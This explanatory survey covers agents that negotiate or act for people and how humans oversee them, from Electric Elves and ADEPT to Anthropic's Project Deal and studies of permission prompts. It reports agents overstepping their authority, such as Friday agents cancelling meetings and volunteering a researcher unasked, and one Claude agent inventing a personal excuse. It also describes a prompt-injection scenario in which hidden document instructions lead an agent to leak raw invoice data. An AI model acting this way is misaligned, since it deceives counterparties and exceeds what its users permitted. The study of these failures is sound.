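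Another limit of bargaining by numbers alone, according to the same paper, is that a counter-offer shows that an agent wants something else but not why. An agent that could explain that an item is out of stock until next month, or promise a reward for accepting, might change what the other side would agree to. ADEPT's agents could not do this, but the language-model agents that later traded for Anthropic's staff bargained in ordinary prose.

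### What the builders learned

ADEPT's quoting system was a prototype. Jennings and colleagues described it in 2000, when BT was planning field trials of a modified version for the following year. They claim that the prototype was more robust and flexible than the workflow software of the time, but they had not measured this because building a conventional system for comparison would have taken several person-years.

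The researchers had to adjust the negotiation model's tactics and strategies extensively by hand before the agents behaved as they wanted. They had designed the whole system from intuition, experience and some trial and error, and they said that this could not continue. They called for a systematic method of designing multi-agent systems and for ready-made components that developers could configure instead of building each agent from scratch.

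The researchers recognised how much BT's data varied and how much work it would take to reconcile, since even within a single company, departments describe the same customer in different ways. ADEPT's agents therefore used BT's own format as the common one for exchanging information, and each outside firm's agent translated its results into that format. If an agent had no direct translation, it could sometimes chain two, for instance by turning its own verdict into a credit rating and the rating into a yes or no. The researchers concluded that developers should build such translation into a system from the start.

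The builders found it hard to show people what the agents were doing. Much of the system's activity happened in negotiations that users did not see, and even the designers struggled to follow it. Staff wanted to know who was dealing with a job and why it had stalled. Managers needed to find bottlenecks, and someone had to be able to work out who was to blame for a bad result.

The researchers added another agent, the *visualiser*, which made agreements with the other agents to report their activity to it. Staff saw a diagram of the quoting process that changed colour as work progressed, while designers could watch the messages between agents and replay them later. After observing designers at work, the researchers judged such a tool essential. They had run no experiments on it, however, and the managers' view was unfinished.

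Lawyers and network designers also wanted to influence the agents, for example by telling them to postpone a job or hurry another department. The researchers thought that each user needed something like a service agreement with the agents, setting out which decisions the agents could make on their own and which were left to the user.

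## Electric Elves: office agents that decide when to ask their users

Electric Elves was a team of software agents that handled routine office work for a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from June 2000. In the mature version, an agent judged each time whether to make a decision alone or ask its user, by comparing the value of the person's answer with the harm done by waiting for it, rather than following the kind of fixed agreement that ADEPT's builders had proposed. Researchers call this *adjustable autonomy*, meaning that control of a decision can pass between agent and person while the system runs.

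### What the agents could sense and change

*Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes a system of about 15 agents. Nine were personal agents, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, and each represented one member of the group. The others did shared jobs, such as tracking flights and matching people to tasks.

A Friday tracked its user's movements through their calendar, their computer activity, a GPS receiver outdoors and infrared signals inside the building. It could contact the user through a window on their workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld computer. It could delay or cancel a meeting, notify the other Fridays of the change, post its user's location on a web page, and fax a lunch order to a restaurant. If a visitor's flight was late, the agents pushed back that day's meetings.

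The agents found presenters for the weekly research meeting by auction. Each user's Friday agent could bid by stating whether the user was able and willing to present, and another agent chose the winner. This resembles a Contract Net, except that the winning agent committed a person to do the work.

Friday often had to act on weak evidence. A user who was across town ten minutes before a meeting might be about to cancel or might be on the way in a taxi. The user usually knew which, but would not have welcomed a question before every meeting.

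### The first version's mistakes

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in a journal in 2002) explains how the first version learned when to ask. Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each situation and asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. A standard learning program called C4.5 used the answers to build two decision trees (sets of branching yes-or-no tests). One tree chose the action and the other chose whether to consult the user.

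Early tests went well. But when the second tree told Friday to consult its user, Friday waited for as long as the answer took, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit: after five minutes without a reply, Friday followed the first tree. In daily use, this version made some serious mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
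- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- A fourth volunteered Milind Tambe, one of the researchers, for a presentation he did not want to give.

More training examples might eventually have fixed the decision trees, but Scerri and colleagues thought this would take a very large number. They also saw a problem with how agents handed decisions to people. Other researchers had proposed that an agent should ask when it was uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when a person's decision had a higher expected value than its own. These rules treat the handover as a single choice between asking and acting. An agent that has chosen to ask keeps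 everyone else waiting if the person is driving and does not reply. A fixed time limit prevents that, but it returns the decision to the agent in the cases where it had judged itself less able to decide.

A late answer may do little harm when the user is working alone, but in a meeting each minute without an answer wastes the time of everyone in the room. The agent therefore has to plan for the possibility that the user won't answer.

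### Strategies for passing a decision back and forth

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of actions. In each action, the agent either gives the decision to someone, possibly itself, or changes the arrangement with the rest of the team to gain time. They write H for handing the decision to the human user, A for the agent deciding, and D for a change of arrangement, such as postponing the meeting. The first version used H(5)A, in which the agent asks the user and decides itself if there is no reply in five minutes. In HDHA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, keeps the question open, and decides itself if there is still no answer.

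Four quantities determine how good a strategy is:

- *Decision quality* is the expected value of a party's decision, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability. It may change over time as the party learns more.
- *Response probability* is the chance that a party will have replied by a given time.
- *Wait cost*, W(t), is the harm to the team if nobody has decided by time t. It stops rising at some deadline, for example when the meeting would have ended anyway.
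- A change of arrangement has a cost of its own, and a value measured by how much time it gains.

For the strategy "ask, then take over at time T", with constant decision qualities, the expected value is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt][Q_A − W(T)].

Q_H and Q_A are the qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t. The first term covers replies that arrive before T, and the second covers cases where no reply has come and the agent decides.

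Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's 6. The person replies at a constant rate of 0.2 a minute, or after five minutes on average, which was also the average reply time of Electric Elves users at their workstations. Waiting t minutes reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1t². While the agent waits, the expected gain from getting the person's decision instead of its own is 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 a minute, and the loss from delay grows by 0.2t a minute. The two rates are equal at t = 4, so the agent should take over after four minutes.

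| Strategy | Chance that the person decides | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 0% | 6.00 |
| Ask, take over after 2 minutes | 33% | 7.01 |
| Ask, take over after 4 minutes | 55% | 7.25 |
| Ask, take over after 10 minutes | 86% | 6.49 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 100% | 5.00 |

Waiting indefinitely is the worst strategy in the table, even though it always gets the best decision. The exact moment of takeover matters much less than whether the agent takes over at all, since taking over after five minutes is worth 7.21.

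The best time to take over depends on the situation. If the agent's decision were worth only 2, because a mistake would be serious, the agent should wait eight minutes. If the person needed an hour on average to reply, as users typically did on a Palm, the agent should take over after only 20 seconds. A fixed limit of five minutes would be wrong in both cases.

If each minute of delay did the same harm as the last, the agent would never have a reason to take the decision back. It would do best to either decide at once or wait as long as necessary, because the choice would be the same after an hour as after a minute. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Taking control back is worthwhile when the harm grows faster as the delay continues, as it does when people are already sitting in the room.

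The agent can also postpone the meeting. Suppose that after four minutes without a reply it can announce a delay that resets the wait cost to its starting point. It then faces the original problem again, which is worth 7.25, whereas deciding now is worth 6. Postponing is therefore worthwhile if its penalty is less than 1.25. But if the penalty doesn't rise, the agent should postpone again four minutes later by the same calculation, and again after that, which is how an agent could end up postponing a meeting 50 times. The researchers increased the penalty for each further delay, since each annoys people more than the last, and ruled out a fourth delay.

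### Choosing a strategy with a Markov decision process

Such a calculation could not be done by hand for every meeting, because circumstances changed as Friday's user moved around. The researchers therefore used a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model for choosing actions whose results are partly random. An MDP lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of moving from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. An algorithm finds a *policy*, a rule that gives the action with the highest expected total reward in each state.

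The worked example becomes an MDP if the agent reviews the situation once a minute. The chance of a reply in any minute is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. The algorithm can work backwards from minute 4. At minute 3, waiting one more minute reduces the payoff by 0.1 × (4² − 3²) = 0.7. The agent then has an 18 per cent chance of a payoff of 10 and an 82 per cent chance of a payoff of 6, before that reduction. Waiting is therefore worth 0.18 × 10 + 0.82 × 6 − 0.7, or about 6.03, which is slightly better than deciding now.

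| Minutes since asking | Value of deciding now | Value of waiting another minute | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 7.14 | Wait |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.63 | Wait |
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.25 | Wait |
| 3 | 6.00 | 6.03 | Wait |
| 4 | 6.00 | 5.83 | Decide |

These values leave out penalties for past delay, which no action can undo. The starting value is a little below 7.25 because in this version every reply arrives at the end of its minute.

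The MDP for a real meeting had 2,800 states, based on features such as the time, the user's location, any reply and earlier changes to the meeting. Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce whether its user would attend. Chalupsky and colleagues describe one resulting policy. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. At the starting time it continues to wait, and five minutes later it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes.

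Scerri and colleagues estimated the value of different strategies. When an active participant in a small meeting was in their office, asking and then taking over scored 41.9, deciding at once scored 14.8, and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a passive participant in a large meeting who was away from the department, asking first and deciding at once both scored 14.6. The researchers chose the numbers behind these scores, so the scores show how the strategies compare under their assumptions and do not measure time saved.

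When the researchers varied the penalty for changing a meeting, Friday consulted its user most when the penalty was intermediate. When it was low, Friday could safely make changes alone, and when it was very high, Friday could safely decide against them. In a test on randomly generated groups of decision-makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases.

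Some decisions did not need an MDP. The weekly auction to choose a presenter had similar stakes and bidding patterns each time, so one strategy was enough. The researchers replaced the general program for closing auctions with three lines of code, which closed them at about the same times as the original program.

### Seven months of use

Ten members of the group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Scerri and colleagues report nearly 700 meetings and say that, for most users, about half were moved or did not take place. Chalupsky and colleagues report 1,128 meetings, of which agents rescheduled 230 and people rescheduled 55. Neither paper explains why the totals differ, but both show that agents made many changes alone and that users often stepped in.

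According to Chalupsky and colleagues, the agents selected the presenter in six of eight auctions, and people intervened in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a visitor. One winner had bid "willing but not capable". Group members stopped sending most of their emails about running late. The agents ordered so many lunches that the owner of a local Subway talked about marketing to computers.

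After the MDP replaced the decision trees, the agents never repeated the earlier catastrophic mistakes. Their remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the MDP worked better in that office, but weaker evidence about other offices, since some users had built the system and knew how it worked.

The researchers also reported problems that better timing could not solve. Users felt they had less privacy when a web page continually showed their location. Unlike a shared calendar, which shows where someone is supposed to be, the page could show that they were somewhere else. Users also worried about the security of the credit card numbers that the agents needed to order lunch.

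Office habits changed too. Some people began arriving a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. In most offices, colleagues wait without comment for someone who is two minutes late, but Friday turned that lateness into a formal change to everyone's schedule. In *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008), Tambe and other members of the team discussed privacy and social norms alongside adjustable autonomy as the project's main lessons.

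Users also wanted more control over when Friday asked them, so the researchers gave them a tool for setting constraints that the MDP had to obey. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required Friday to ask in certain situations. Users could set these constraints without knowing anything about probabilities or rewards. Ten constraints collected from all the users ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model, but left many decisions to the MDP.

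### How often people approve and interrupt agents today

Recent figures from programming show how often users let an agent act without asking. By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file, but the user can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions.

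Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approvals, so the figures don't show how closely anyone was watching. People who keep using the tool for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

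The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions).

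Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (individual actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that its customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks but 67 per cent for complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. A language model classified the calls from the information available about each one, and would have missed any checks that customers made later. All the data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

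### Whether approval requests get real attention

Scerri and colleagues assumed that any reply from a user would be correct. They recognised that sending a user many decisions at once would slow the replies, but their model did not allow for less accurate ones. If a hurried answer in the worked example were worth 7 instead of 10, the agent should wait only one minute, and asking would be worth 6.09, barely more than the 6 it could get by deciding alone.

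Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and says that people stop paying close attention when they are asked too often. The acceptance rate does not prove that users are inattentive, because most requests may deserve approval. A better test is whether people can tell good requests from bad ones.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who has not followed the earlier steps. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using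 one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

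With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests, largely because the prompt left out information they needed. Adding information accounted for most of the improvement. Rearranging the same facts may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect was a 7.9-percentage-point reduction in these approvals, but the 95 per cent interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

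The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show much about fatigue after months of prompts. Half of the requests were unsafe, probably a far higher share than an office worker would see, and people who rarely see unsafe requests may be less alert. The best design was slower and more demanding than the conventional one, and people who receive many requests a day may not spend 33 seconds on each.

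*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the action would do. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains. The study collected only cases that had gone wrong, so it does not measure how often automatic approval does harm.

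Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The care people took varied with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. This is a problem for any agent that learns from its user's answers, as the first Friday did. *Let the Agent Do It?* also describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. But rules that users wrote beforehand stopped fewer such actions than approving each action did, so they are not an easy replacement.

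In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe checking less carefully but might not notice when they were doing it. Watching continuously also has drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that used websites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision helped, mainly because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But dividing their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen increased their mental load and made them less aware of the manipulation.

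One response is for agents to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area where they can do little damage, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent. This works only if somebody has set the sandbox's limits correctly. Another response is to involve people at other stages. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits before work began, revised the plan with the agent, monitored its actions and reviewed the results. An organisation can also require approval for certain actions, whatever the individual user prefers.

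Another option is to let a second language model approve actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this was often the only alternative to frequent prompts in commercial agents, and that users might have little or no control over the reviewing model. In Claude Code's version, auto mode, the reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a test on Anthropic's own traffic. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than no checks but may be worse than careful approval by a person.

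Auto mode is a simple transfer-of-control strategy. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user to decide. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the system ends the process. Friday eventually had to decide because colleagues were waiting, but a programming task can often stay unfinished until someone returns.

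## Anthropic's staff markets: language-model agents that trade for employees

For a week in December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let software agents buy and sell their belongings. The employees could not approve or stop a deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment, in which every agent ran on one of the company's Claude models. In September 2026 Anthropic published a second experiment, in which 201 employees exchanged books. These agents haggled in ordinary prose and chose their own offers, unlike ADEPT's agents, which bargained with formulas that their designers tuned by hand.

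### From an interview to a sale

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave, and the answers became the agent's standing instructions. One employee, Mark, wanted his agent to be nice to his coworkers and not to haggle. Another, Brian, wanted very low opening offers. Rowan asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Anthropic gave everyone a $100 budget, which it paid afterwards as a gift card, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent.

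The market ran on Slack, the company's messaging platform. The system picked agents at random to take a turn, in which they could list an item, make an offer for someone else's or close a deal. The agents had no fixed bargaining protocol, but once two of them had agreed, they drew up the deal and confirmed it. That step made clear which message counted as a commitment, something A2A leaves companies to settle between themselves. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

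The sale of a broken folding bicycle shows how the agents bargained. Rowan's agent posted a request for any kind of bike and said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent suggested about $75. Rowan's agent pointed to the repairs the bike needed and offered $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and Rowan's agent accepted. Crowston and Malone had expected companies to keep their agents' limits extremely secret, but Rowan's agent disclosed its budget in its first message, and the seller's agent still asked for less than that.

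The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Participants said they were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

Some deals showed how little the agents knew about the people they represented. One bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how accurately Claude had guessed his taste, but asking him would have prevented the purchase. While two other agents were arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one explained a delay by claiming it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. The visit went ahead and nobody was harmed, but an invented detail about a product's condition could have cost a buyer money. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents in the real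 world without human approval, as it did in this experiment.

### The stronger and the weaker model

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In runs B and C, each participant's agent was equally likely to use Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only run A led to real exchanges. Participants could watch runs A and B on Slack, but they did not learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until they completed a survey.

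The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the difference that Opus made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 | The same people in runs B and C |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 | Runs B and C, allowing for differences between sellers |
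| Price of an item, Opus selling | $3.64 higher | 0.011 | 44 items sold by Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other |
| Price of an item, Opus selling, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 | All 782 deals in the four runs |
| Price of an item, Opus buying, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 | All 782 deals in the four runs |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 | Runs B and C, allowing for differences between people |

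A gain of two or three dollars per item is substantial against a median price of $12. The bicycle that Opus sold for $65 went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller. Some of the advantage came from the opening price. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and a buyer negotiated it down to $35.

Anthropic also reports that items Opus sold to Haiku averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus was both buyer and seller. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods. The table's estimates are more reliable because they compare prices for the same item. But Anthropic did not randomise which deals went through, so the estimates may overstate how well Opus haggled if it was also better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

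The results are weaker evidence of what would happen if everyone switched to the stronger model. The real run, with Opus on both sides of every deal, produced 186 of the 782 deals, slightly under a quarter, so there is no sign that an all-Opus market traded more. The two extra deals for each Opus user in the mixed runs may largely have been deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made. As in ADEPT's simulations, a better price for one side also meant a worse price for the other.

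Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Claude read the interviews to identify participants who had asked for aggressive tactics. Goods from these sellers sold for about $6 more, but the sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant gain, and buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

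### Whether the losers noticed

Anthropic suggests that if such gaps arise in real markets, people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. Its main evidence is that participants gave almost identical average fairness ratings to deals made by Opus (4.05) and Haiku (4.06). The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both.

These averages could hide a disadvantage. If the two ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, a Haiku user who sold too cheaply and one who paid too much would have given ratings on opposite sides of 4 that cancelled out. The ratings also covered only completed deals, not the two deals that each Haiku user missed. And a deal can be fair without being the best available. If the bicycle's owner would have taken $30, then $38 left both sides better off, and she could reasonably have called it fair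 even after seeing that the bicycle had sold for $65 in another run.

A better test is how participants ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. They saw the results of all the runs side by side, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Chance could easily produce such a split (p = 0.345), but the small sample made the test weak. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if two-thirds of all such people preferred Opus's results, a sample of this size would usually fail to produce a significant result.

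The survey found no clear effect on ratings when the sums at stake were a few dollars, which does not establish that people cannot tell the difference. Anthropic's worry is still plausible because, outside an experiment, nobody sees the other runs. Someone whose agent sold a bicycle for $38 would never learn that another agent could have sold it for $65.

Access to stronger agents already depends partly on money. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that personal agents in the United States now negotiate their users' bills with customer services. OpenAI offers its version, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, only on certain paid plans.

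### The book exchange

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes the book exchange as a more controlled sequel. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books on an open trading floor and struck deals, aiming for everyone to take home something they would enjoy. Afterwards, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

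Claude ranked the books by how well they seemed to suit each person, and Clubic reports that Anthropic used this ranking to score each agent's performance. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, which let Anthropic check how well each agent understood the person it represented. (NDTV Profit reports that participants gave their agents ranked lists, but Anthropic describes the agents as working from the conversation.) The agents' rankings agreed with the participants' own on 61 per cent of pairs, which is typically about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make. Guessing would have got 22 or 23 right.

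Anthropic told half the agents to be "ruthless" and the other half to also make sure everyone left with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often but scored only 0.02 points lower on average. Using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12 points. The score ran from 0 to 1, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article that cites Anthropic's report. On a list of 50 books with evenly spaced scores, the difference in instructions would equal about one place and the difference in models about six.

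This is better evidence about instructions than Project Deal, because Anthropic set the instructions and the repeated runs averaged out much of the luck in who met whom. But the conclusion that the model matters more than the instructions depends on the models and instructions compared. Haiku is Anthropic's cheapest model and Opus is much more powerful, whereas the two sets of instructions overlapped. An agent told to accept the first book anyone offered would probably have done worse by far more than 0.02 points.

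The 0.12 points also do not translate directly into better reading. Suppose an agent exchanges one book for another that Claude ranks higher. If the 61 per cent agreement applies to that pair, the participant would regret the exchange about four times in ten. Claude was probably right more often about books far apart on its list, so a large improvement in score is more likely than a small one to mean that the participant got a book they preferred. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their participants. A stronger negotiator would not fix this, because it would only be better at getting the book that Claude thinks the person wants.

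According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers compare the agents with human intermediaries, noting that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The 61 per cent figure shows why a test of bargaining skill alone would not be enough.

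### What a market among colleagues can show

The experiments give good evidence that Opus bargained better than Haiku in these markets, because Anthropic assigned the models at random in Project Deal's mixed runs and the same people and goods appeared in each run. Anthropic also cites earlier research by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) as reaching similar conclusions about model size and negotiating ability.

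It is harder to know what would happen among strangers. Project Deal's participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company and would see each other again, and Mark's instructions show that some cared more about goodwill than price. They traded cheap goods using money from their employer. People selling a car or negotiating a salary would probably give longer instructions, ask to approve the final terms and check the result more carefully. That might reduce the losses from a weak agent, or at least make them easier to notice.

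All the agents were also versions of Claude. Models with similar training may find it easy to agree, for instance by splitting the difference, and an agent from another company might exploit that habit. Anthropic says it did not make the Project Deal market especially competitive or adversarial. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic says it is still very uncertain about what such interactions look like at scale.

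Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the models it tested and a finding that the more powerful one gets better deals is good advertising. But it published the less flattering results too, including the weak effect on satisfaction and the agents' fabrications. A firm thinking of buying such agents would need to work out whether a gain of two or three dollars an item would cover the extra cost of running Opus.

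A less obvious weakness of the book exchange is that Claude interviewed the participants, ranked the books for them and traded on their behalf, and the score was then based on Claude's own ranking. If Claude misunderstood someone in the interview, the agent would pursue the wrong book and still receive a high score for getting it. Only the participants' own rankings could reveal the mistake. Project Deal's price comparisons do not have this problem, because the value of a dollar does not depend on what Claude believes about the seller.

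### Reported work on negotiating norms

Anthropic may now be writing rules for agents of this kind. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, who said that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers represent a client while still respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

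One source said that the company was exploring "negotiating norms" for agents whose users want conflicting things. These would cover how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of the other side's agent without becoming paranoid. Another idea was for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic and IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则*, a Chinese summary of the article, attribute this second idea to a different person, while Realtid attributes it to the same source. Either way, each detail appears to come from a single person.

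The staff markets show why agents need a rule for when to consult their users. Project Deal's agents never checked back with their users, which made trading fast but allowed the duplicate snowboard purchase. An agent that asked before every counter-offer would cause the interruptions that Electric Elves tried to avoid, and might lose the item to a quicker buyer.

Trust involves a similar trade-off. An agent that believes everything it reads can be manipulated, for example by hidden instructions like those one agent used against its opponents in a negotiation competition at MIT. But an agent that suspects every message would turn down good deals, and it would have had little reason for suspicion in Project Deal, where the other agents were working for colleagues.

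A signed document would mainly help the other side, which could check that an agent had authority to spend $65 on a bicycle. Clubic compares it to a mandate in French law, which limits a representative to the powers the principal has granted, though an AI agent is not a legal person. The document would be less help to a user whose agent had misunderstood them, because it could record only what they had thought to specify.

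With no legislation yet, the companies that build the agents are writing these rules themselves. Clubic reports that France's competition authority called in July for open standards in commerce between agents, so that no dominant company could dictate the rules. The authority also said that several firms it had questioned were concerned that agents negotiating prices with one another might collude.

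## The MIT negotiation competition: which agents win and how

Anthropic's experiments suggested that an agent's model matters more than its instructions, but they compared only a few kinds of instructions. In February 2025, MIT researchers ran a competition in which every agent used the same model and 278 people tried to write the best instructions for it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results, which later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

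The organisers modelled the competition on the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. People sent Axelrod programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

### Who wrote the instructions and how the agents met

The participants came from more than 40 countries and joined through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. About three in ten had considerable or extensive negotiation experience, and about a fifth had no background in computer science. Each wrote a prompt, a set of instructions that had to work for any role. The organisers gave each prompt to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024, along with the details of the scenario. They also told the model to behave as if it had never learned anything about negotiation, because in pilot tests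 this made it follow the participants' advice more closely.

Participants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then entered an agent in a preliminary round about a used table, a scenario they had not seen. After getting feedback, they could revise their prompts for a final round with three scenarios.

| Round | Scenario | Agents | Negotiations | Ended in a deal | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
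| Preliminary | Price of a used table | 254 | 64,262 | 75% | 7.4 |
| Final | Price of a used chair | 197 | 38,612 | 68% | 10.4 |
| Final | Employment contract | 197 | 38,612 | 69% | 12.6 |
| Final | Rental contract | 197 | 38,612 | 63% | 19.9 |

The competition included 180,098 negotiations in total. Recent press accounts of "more than 180,000", such as NDTV Profit's, therefore refer to this competition and not to a new study. Some passages of the paper give a figure of about 120,000, which is close to the 115,836 negotiations of the final round alone.

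In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role (buyer and seller, for example), so no agent could do well just by drawing weak opponents. The paper says in places that each pair met once, but its totals require two meetings.

The organisers scored the agents on the value they claimed, the value they created, the impression they left on the other side and the number of messages they needed. In the price negotiations, value claimed is the difference between the agreed price and what the agent could get elsewhere. If a used-furniture shop would pay $50 for the chair and the agent sells it for $80, the agent claims $30. In the contract negotiations, an agent earned up to 3,500 points depending on the terms, or 500 if there was no deal.

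To measure impressions, the researchers had the opposing agents fill in a questionnaire designed for human negotiators, about matters such as fairness and the relationship. They tested this method against 228 ratings by people, asking an AI agent to read each transcript and answer as the person who had rated it. The agent's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's, so agents' ratings are a rough guide to how people would react.

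### Claiming value and creating value

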